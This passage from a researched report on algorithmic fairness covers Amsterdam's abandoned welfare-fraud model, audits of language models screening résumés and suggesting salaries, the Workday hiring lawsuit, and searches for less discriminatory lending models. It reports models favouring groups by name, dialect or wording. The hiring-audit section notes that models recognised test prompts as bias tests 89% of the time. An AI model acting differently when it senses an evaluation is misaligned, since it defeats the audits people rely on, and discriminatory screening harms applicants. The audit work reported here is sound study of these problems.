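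More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they supported the same conclusions. The city also supplied separate totals for each of eight characteristics, such as sex, citizenship and parenthood, so the totals can't show how the model treated migrant women, which was de Zwart's concern.

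The published accounts also differ on whether people screened the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process, so the city couldn't compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot can't show whether Smart Check was more or less biased than caseworkers would have been with the same applicants.

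### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

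Only weeks earlier, the city's executive had defended algorithms in general in a letter to the local audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The executive argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

When the pilot stopped, applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials when nobody had systematically tried to correct the officials. The question is fair, but it doesn't justify using Smart Check, which had not proved better than the caseworkers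 at finding problems and had led to more investigations.

The city promised a report on bias among its staff and postponed it several times. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that a second person checks every decision on an application. He also announced a trial that would add random checks to the usual ones, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks would also be useful for any future model, because they show how common errors are in each group. A city can't learn that from investigations of people its staff already suspected.

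### Objections to the project itself

Some of the welfare recipients Smart Check was supposed to treat fairly opposed it entirely. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. The municipal website Open Research Amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. But in March 2022 the council told the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

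Equalising the false positive share spreads wrongful investigations evenly, but it can't answer the council's objection, which was about whether the city should score all applicants to find a few offenders. The city's better answer was that early checks also protect applicants, because people who receive too much money by mistake may have to pay it back. Honest mistakes can cause such debts, so the 3% figure understates how many applications might benefit from a check. The city hoped that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, but the pilot gave no reason to believe these projections.

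De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, confirmed that they had distrusted the project from the start and said they had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Her objection therefore applies to the city's suspicion of welfare recipients, whether a model or a caseworker acts on it. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden of documenting every change in a person's circumstances.

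De Zwart objected to using data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He suggested the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The trade union FNV and the civil rights coalition Platform Burgerrechten (2021) had made a similar appeal in Rotterdam. They asked the council to help welfare recipients with their paperwork and to stop profiling them until it was clear whether profiling could be lawful.

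An advisory committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit took a less absolute view after studying the Rotterdam case. It concluded that cities may, under strict conditions, use algorithms to select welfare recipients for re-examination (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). Cities should be able to explain how recipients are selected, and should also choose some at random and have experts choose others, so that a model's past choices don't determine its future data. The committee would allow more kinds of profiling if re-examinations were meant to help people correct mistakes. It accepted age as an input, which Amsterdam had excluded at its clients' request, and rejected sex, postcode, literacy and number of children.

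### Welfare algorithms since Smart Check

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city still uses algorithms in other services for people with low incomes. Since July 2025, the *Discharge advice tool*, listed in the Algorithm Register, has identified requests that qualify for relief from municipal taxes, and an employee makes the final decision. Another tool compares self-employed people's answers with official records and, according to the register, grants about 5% of applications without an employee's involvement. These tools identify people to approve, so applicants they miss don't become suspects. They can still be unfair if they speed up approval for some groups more than others.

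Other European systems have faced more conflict. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own risk model for bias. By 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and people with low incomes. In Denmark, researchers examined the welfare agency's fraud-control algorithms between 2022 and 2024. They write in an article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that one of the companies developing the models cited confidentiality when it declined to give them more information.

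After suspending its model, Rotterdam began developing a new algorithm for re-examining welfare recipients, which was in its pilot phase at the time of Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023). The city also set up a register and internal rules for algorithms. Its audit office later found more than 60 algorithms that might be risky, some of them missing from the register, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. The office's main criticism was that civil servants were still deciding which ethical risks to accept, which it said was a job for elected politicians. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, had a similar complaint about Smart Check. The council learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years, and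 never got to vote on what counted as bias or when profiling was justified.

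## Language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own past cases, and Amazon trained its recruiting models on résumés it had received. An employer can use a large language model without training it, by pasting in a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. Any preference for one group then comes largely from the model's existing training, which another company did mostly for purposes unrelated to hiring and which the employer can't inspect.

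### How a language model can come to favour a group

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of websites, books and other writing. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

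Suppose that the words "The nurse said that" continue with "she" in 90% of the training texts and "he" in 10%. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average loss is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q is 0.9. The specification at this stage is to predict what people write, so a model that reproduces the stereotype is working correctly. Names can pick up associations in the same way, if people with some names appear more often than others in stories about promotions or arrests.

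Developers then train the model to give answers that people like. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r, so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. People tend to mark down openly prejudiced answers, so this training can weaken or even reverse the associations from the first stage. But someone who sees the model reject one applicant can't tell whether it would have accepted the same résumé under another name, so the people whose preferences guide the training can't see small differences in how the model treats groups.

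The employer's prompt can also affect the result. Asking for people who fit the company's culture may trigger different associations in the model than asking it to check for a qualification. The prompt can include an instruction to ignore race and sex.

### Changing only the name

Collier's experiment at St George's was a paired audit of one applicant. Economists have long run much larger paired audits of human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names.

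*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies the method to 14 language models. The researchers invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American job advertisements, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, and the model output "yes" or "no" for a phone interview.

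The result is the difference in callback rates, meaning the percentage of White-named applicants who got a "yes" minus the percentage of Black-named ones who did. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer cancel out. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", c is the number in which only the Black-named one did, and n is the number of pairs, then

gap = 100 × (b − c)/n.

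For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test checks this by calculating (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). The result is 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues conclude that this gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap found in a field experiment on 108 large American companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, in a later study of language models, report a gap of 2.1 points for the same experiment. On that figure, GPT-3.5-turbo treated Black-named applicants about as unequally as human recruiters did.

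None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The researchers also compared men with women for 13 of the 14 models. In the selected results below, positive numbers favour White names or men, and asterisks mark gaps too small to distinguish from zero.

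| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14* | +0.11* |

Decisions against one group can offset decisions against the other, so names can matter even when the gap is near zero. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs. The published figures imply that about 2,180 White-named applicants and 1,460 Black-named ones were denied a callback that the other applicant in the pair received. Even the later model with the fewest disagreements treated the applicants differently in 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Some of these differences may be random, since language models don't always repeat their answers, but a small average gap doesn't help an applicant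 who loses an interview this way.

### Whether later training reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences first pushed models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as developers got better at it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But the models also differ in size and training text, and the researchers didn't test the account more directly by auditing a model before and after its later training.

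The account also relies on a single model from 2023, and other models from that year behaved differently. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of that generation, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. At least for gender, then, it was already common before 2024 for models to favor the group that employers have traditionally disadvantaged.

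Gao and colleagues also see signs that one mechanism is behind both the racial and gender gaps, because models that favoured Black names tended to favour women. Claude 3 Haiku fits this idea poorly, since it had the largest gap in favour of women, 5.80 points, but no significant gap by race.

Later training may also remove open prejudice while leaving less obvious associations in place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about whoever wrote them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the prompts never mentioned race. Training on human preferences had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but not removed the prejudice against the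 dialect. An audit that changes only the name on a résumé in standard English would miss this prejudice.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported a similar split in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025). They adapted a psychological test of implicit association, in which a model pairs words such as names with, for example, pleasant or unpleasant words. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly still paired words in stereotyped ways and made stereotyped choices when they had to decide between two people. Pairing words differs greatly from hiring, but the finding about choices suggests that auditors should ask models to compare applicants as well as judge them individually.

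### An audit that found almost no bias

A study of charitable aid had reported such a difference. The models it tested favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looks for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

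Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering four group contrasts in three fields and three formats. With that many tests, about two would look significant by chance alone, so they applied a standard correction, and none of the 36 was significant after it. In hiring, callback rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, and the data made it unlikely that the gap was more than about half a point in either direction. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study.

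A study can also miss a disparity because it isn't sensitive enough. To check their method's sensitivity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the medical rankings. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They then collected many more hiring rankings, which ruled out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study (0.067 positions). For lending and medicine, a penalty of that size remains possible.

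The audit also raised a doubt about the usual method. The researchers showed models the requests they had used earlier to have one résumé ranked under four names, and asked what the requests were for. The models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, and had ranked the four candidates equal every time. They also gave ties whenever identical résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings are not clear evidence that the models behaved well because they were being tested. A tie is the right answer for identical résumés, so it does not show how a model would treat applicants who differ.

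Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons, in which the four résumés differed in quality and each racial group had the stronger résumé equally often. When they asked the models an open question about the purpose of these requests, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test.

The order of the list mattered at least as much as race or gender. The first candidate in a disguised list gained 0.11 positions, nearly twice the largest effect for any group, although that difference could be due to chance. If an employer listed applicants alphabetically, the advantage of being first would slightly favour the same surnames in every search, much like Friedman and Nissenbaum's screen of suppliers.

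### Higher salaries for men, partly because of wording

A language model can favor one group when choosing whom to interview and another when suggesting salaries. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women but suggested lower pay for them. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined. Telling the models to uphold diversity and fairness didn't reliably reduce it, and neither did asking them for reasons.

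*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) examines pay on a larger scale. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same qualifications and past jobs. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men than for women, by 0.98 to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

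Besides changing the name, the researchers added stereotyped descriptions to the versions, so a woman might be called "empathetic" and a man "decisive", or a woman a "people manager" and a man a "technical lead". To separate the two influences, they swapped the descriptions in 300 of the résumés, so that some women had the male wording and some men the female wording. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimates of four of the models in the role of the ordinary recruiter. The name line also includes the title (such as Mr. or Ms.) and the pronouns.

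| Model | Male name line | Male wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The asterisk marks an effect that could be due to chance. In the senior expert role, only Llama's estimate was still significantly higher for the male name line, but the male wording raised every model's estimate.

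Paying an applicant less for the same résumé because the name has "Ms." in front of it looks like direct discrimination, while paying less for "empathetic" than for "decisive" is closer to indirect discrimination. The second would disadvantage women if their real résumés contained more words like "empathetic". This study can't establish how much that matters in practice, because a language model wrote most of the descriptions and the researchers gave every woman the female ones. A recruiter could also reasonably read "technical lead" and "people manager" as evidence of different experience, so part of the pay gap may reflect the job rather than gender.

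### Borderline applicants and realistic prompts

These audits disagree partly because they used different models, résumés and questions. A fixed preference in one model can also produce very different gaps in callbacks, depending on how many applicants are borderline.

Gao and colleagues used a setting called temperature zero, at which a model always gives the answer with the higher probability. If a Black name raises the probability of a "yes" by 2 percentage points, it changes the answer only for applicants whose probability would be between 48% and 50% with a White name. The gap in callbacks therefore equals the share of applicants in that band. It is 2 points if applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, zero if every applicant is clearly strong or clearly weak, and 20 points if a fifth of applicants fall in the band.

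This may explain some of the difference between the two name audits. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for hiring, which may have included few borderline ones, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements. The results also conflict less than they seem to. Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B, and Gao and colleagues found that it had a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. If only one of Vohra and Ravikiran's five models had a gap of that size, it would move their combined figure by 0.2 points.

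The prompt can change which applicants are borderline. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the employer, job title, place and date of each advertisement, whereas a real employer would describe the job and perhaps ask for the best few applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details of this kind, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Simple instructions against bias, which had seemed to work without these details, then failed. Interview rates differed by as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, which is several times the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that passed an audit with a short prompt would also pass with the employer's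 own prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the models from the inside. As a model processes a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared activations for texts about different groups to find a direction v, of length 1, that tracked race or gender. They then replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv,

where c is a constant. The middle term removes whatever the activation contained along v, and the last puts the same neutral amount back for everyone. This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5, with little loss of general ability.

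The method needs access to a model's internal numbers. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't have that access, so the developer would have to apply the method. A preference for words like "decisive" can also lower women's estimated pay even if the model has no information about anyone's gender, and the method wouldn't necessarily help with that.

### The lawsuit against Workday

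All of these researchers tested general models with their own prompts. A hiring product can use different prompts and add rules and cut-offs, and recruiters can follow or ignore its advice, so the audits don't establish whether any product on the market discriminates. A federal court in San Francisco is now considering that question in a case against Workday, which supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations.

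Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its software and got none. According to HR Dive, many of the rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a machine had made them. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks found that language models can infer race from an applicant's college and change their decisions as a result, but nobody has shown that Workday's software does this.

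A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, by the plaintiffs' figures, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Among millions of applicants there would be many such people, even without discrimination. A quick rejection could also come from a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a licence.

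The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools put Black, female, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases, as Amazon's models did. Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false, and says that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". If the technology does look only at qualifications, it does not discriminate directly, but it could still discriminate indirectly. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". It could underrate older applicants without any data on their age if, for instance, they tended to describe the same skills in older terms.

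Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on unequal effects, as Marbella (2026) reports in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. She held in 2024 that Workday could be liable even though it wasn't the employer, because its customers had allegedly delegated some of the rejection of applicants to its software.

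On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over since September 2020. In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin rejected Workday's argument that the collective had no members because the company doesn't recommend applicants. Lin reasoned that a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match could count as a refusal to recommend someone. But at this stage Lin had to decide little more than whether the allegations were plausible, and the only direct consequence was that other applicants would hear about the case. Lin later ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features, according to HR Dive.

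Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026 and later refused to let the company appeal immediately. On June 22 she ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law, even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants without deciding whether it was true. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she did so because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

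On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of those people. It also argues that employers choose whether to switch the features on, and that the three features the plaintiffs challenge came from two companies and were trained on different data. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the records they obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

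Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to blaming the software for any particular rejection, but it doesn't rule out discrimination, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected many times wherever they applied. A better test would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at employers that had enabled the feature with the gap at employers that had not. The missing ages make this difficult but perhaps not impossible. In an earlier case against Google, a court had the lawyers work out how to estimate ages from graduation dates.

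Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. To establish a case based on unequal effects, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. The court hasn't yet ruled on the evidence for any of these three points. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs can't check the results. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data.

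## Lending models and the search for a less discriminatory one

An employer that rents a language model has to use it more or less as it is, but a lender that trains its own credit model can retrain it with a different random starting point or a different sample of past borrowers. The second model can predict repayment about as well as the first, yet the two may approve different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. A lender that keeps the first good model it finds is therefore choosing it over other possible models, even if nobody there thinks of it as a choice.

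### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a lender tests two models on the records of 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, A and B. Of these, 800 borrowers in group A and 700 in group B repaid their loans.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved and repaid | 740 | 710 |
| Group A: approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Group B: approved and repaid | 560 | 590 |
| Group B: approved and defaulted | 40 | 50 |
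| Approval rate, group A | 80% | 76% |
| Approval rate, group B | 60% | 64% |
| Group B's rate as a share of group A's | 75% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Each model approves 1,300 good loans and 100 bad ones, so if all loans are the same size, the lender earns the same from both. But Model 2 approves 40 more people from group B and 40 fewer from group A than Model 1 does. Under Model 1, group B's approval rate is less than 80% of group A's, which would need an explanation by a rule of thumb from American employment law. Model 2 raises the ratio enough to meet the 80% threshold.

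Models can differ like this because many applicants are close to the cut-off, where any model makes mistakes. Model 1 might rely on long credit histories, which good borrowers in group B tend to lack, while Model 2 might rely on steady income.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured this variation by training thousands of models on samples of 3,000 records from public data on income, employment and mortgages. The gap between two groups' selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Real lenders train on far more records, which Hays and colleagues expect would make the models more alike.

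The gains from retraining alone may be modest. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained models up to 100 times, kept the one with the smallest gap, and tested it on new data. On a set of census records, the chosen model's gap was 4.5 points smaller than the average model's for decision trees and 1 point smaller for random forests (which combine many trees), with no significant loss of performance. For logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap was 1.7 points smaller but predictions were slightly worse. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no reliable improvement.

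### What an accurate model proves in court

American disparate impact law examines a practice in three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the practice produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need. A lender would usually point to its model's accuracy.
3. The person suing can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which meets the same need with a smaller disparity.

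Showing that its model is accurate gets a lender past the second step, but not the third. A rejected applicant from group B could in principle defeat a lender that used Model 1 by producing Model 2, but in practice applicants have neither the model nor the data. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) notes that courts rarely reach the third step and that regulators' cases usually settle before anyone argues about it.

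As a result, nobody has settled how good an alternative has to be. Hays and colleagues quote the US housing department as ruling out alternatives with "materially greater costs" in 2020, then saying in 2023 that an alternative could add some cost and still qualify. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some lenders accept a model within one or two percentage points of the original's performance, and some accept one within the original's margin of statistical error. Others ask only that the alternative beat an earlier version of their own system.

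*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to look for alternatives themselves, because it makes little sense to call a disparity necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. That seems right, particularly since only the company can retrain the model cheaply.

European law already puts more of this burden on the defendant. Once a claimant establishes a presumption of indirect discrimination, the defendant has to rebut it, as Meta had to in the Netherlands. The defendant must show that it had a legitimate aim (such as avoiding bad loans), that its method suited that aim, and that no less discriminatory method would have achieved it. Courts may also ask whether the harm to the group is out of proportion to the benefit.

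Accuracy helps to show that a model suits its aim, but a European lender using Model 1 would itself have to explain why it hadn't used something like Model 2. A model with no equally accurate alternative could also fail the proportionality requirement, if a tiny gain in accuracy put one group at a great disadvantage. That model would pass a strict reading of the American test. The European test is harder to apply in advance because no formula sets how much burden is too much.

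### How lenders search

American lenders have looked for less discriminatory models for years, mostly out of public view. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors described this work. Lenders usually start by sorting a model's possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists, with red for those too close to a protected attribute. They then compare approval rates by group, often estimating race from surnames and addresses. Most test only for race and sex, although the law also covers age and other attributes.

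If a gap appears, lenders usually remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. This works poorly when a model has hundreds of related inputs, because the others make up for the missing one. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models with different designs and pick the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2% of the best.

Managers often refuse even a small loss in performance. One vendor described a model that scored 0.5 on a standard measure of how well it separated defaulters from other borrowers. Its developers rejected alternatives that scored 0.48 and 0.49. The same vendor said that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% over time before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates such a decline from neglect can't easily justify rejecting a smaller one that would reduce discrimination.

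One bank's lawyer said the bank considers a model low-risk if its predicted default rate for each group matches that group's past rate. This check skips the third step of the legal test, which is to look for a less discriminatory alternative. A model can pass the check even if an equally accurate model has a smaller gap between groups.

Gillis and colleagues propose a more systematic search. For an existing model f₀, they look for a linear model f (one that adds up weighted facts about the applicant) that solves this problem:

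minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀).

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people the lender refuses among those who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share it approves among those who would default. The gap is the difference in FNR between groups. Requiring both error rates to stay the same is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a lender loses more from a default than from a missed customer.

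The method can also prove that no better linear model exists for the data, which would give an honest lender a defence. Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two kinds of existing model and three sets of lending conditions. They found a less discriminatory alternative in all 18, and the improvement held up on separate test data in 15.

In the best-known dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, one audit cut the gap from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points while slightly reducing both kinds of error. The groups were people with long and short credit files, not races, so the result shows that the method can narrow a gap but not how much racial disparity it would remove. The German results need even more caution. In one audit, the alternative model refused none of the people who would repay, while the original refused 36.2% of them, but the audit sample had only about 200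 people and 56 inputs, so the method had probably fitted the quirks of that sample.

Comparing different types of model takes fewer resources. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) call this a horizontal search in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, and tried it with five standard types on American mortgage applications from 2021. The difference between Black and White applicants' false positive rates ranged from 4 percentage points for one type to 43 for random forests.

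The researchers then simulated a lender with $1 billion that approved the applicants with the lowest predicted risk until the money ran out. The random forest that excluded race produced the highest expected value of loans, but the lender refused more Black applicants with it than with most other models. The lender refused the fewest Black applicants with a simpler model that included race. Samad and colleagues had read the 43-point difference as a disadvantage for White applicants, and the simulation shows why they recommend looking at simulated loans as well as fairness statistics.

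Their study is weak evidence about good lending, however, because the mortgage data don't record who repaid. The models instead learned to predict whether lenders had approved each application, and the simulation assumed that every applicant they refused would have defaulted. A model that copied unfair refusals would therefore look accurate, as the program at St George's did. Random forests were the most accurate, at just over 67%, so choosing another type of model meant losing some accuracy.

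### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans, let outsiders observe a search for a less discriminatory model. After campaigners objected to its use of information about applicants' education, Upstart agreed in 2020 with two civil rights and consumer groups that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor. The monitor reported that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It then identified alternatives with smaller disparities, but Upstart objected that they were less accurate. The monitor's final report, in 2024, recorded an impasse over how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

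Part of the disagreement was statistical. A test on a limited number of borrowers only estimates a model's accuracy, so a small measured difference between two models may be due to chance. Counting every such difference as a business loss would rule out almost any alternative model. But a lender can reasonably answer that a small difference, if real, becomes expensive over many thousands of loans.

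Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the company's own method of searching. In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's predictions. The developer trains the first model to minimise

(its error in predicting repayment) − λ × (the second model's error in guessing the group),

where λ sets how much the developer cares about hiding group membership. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the first model gives up some accuracy to make its predictions less revealing. Upstart says the method improves fairness while keeping its commitment to accurate risk assessment, but the monitor's impasse was about exactly that balance.

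### When better predictions widen the gap

A more accurate model can also increase the disparity between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster and colleagues compared older and newer ways of predicting mortgage default. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to benefit from the change.

For example, suppose a simple model gives everyone with a middling credit record the same 11.4% chance of default. The lender accepts only people below 10%, so it refuses them all. A better model separates them into people with a 6% chance of default and people with an 18% chance. If 70% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B have a 6% chance, the lender now approves those people. Many people gain a loan and nobody loses one, but the gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from zero to 30 points.

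The old model wouldn't count as a less discriminatory alternative, because it serves the lender much worse. But anyone who judged the two models only by the gap would prefer the one that refused everybody. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) warns that narrowing a gap in outcomes can also make decisions less accurate for the most vulnerable borrowers. A loan that someone can't repay harms them too. The paper suggests that regulators weigh equal outcomes and equal accuracy together.

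### How far a search can go

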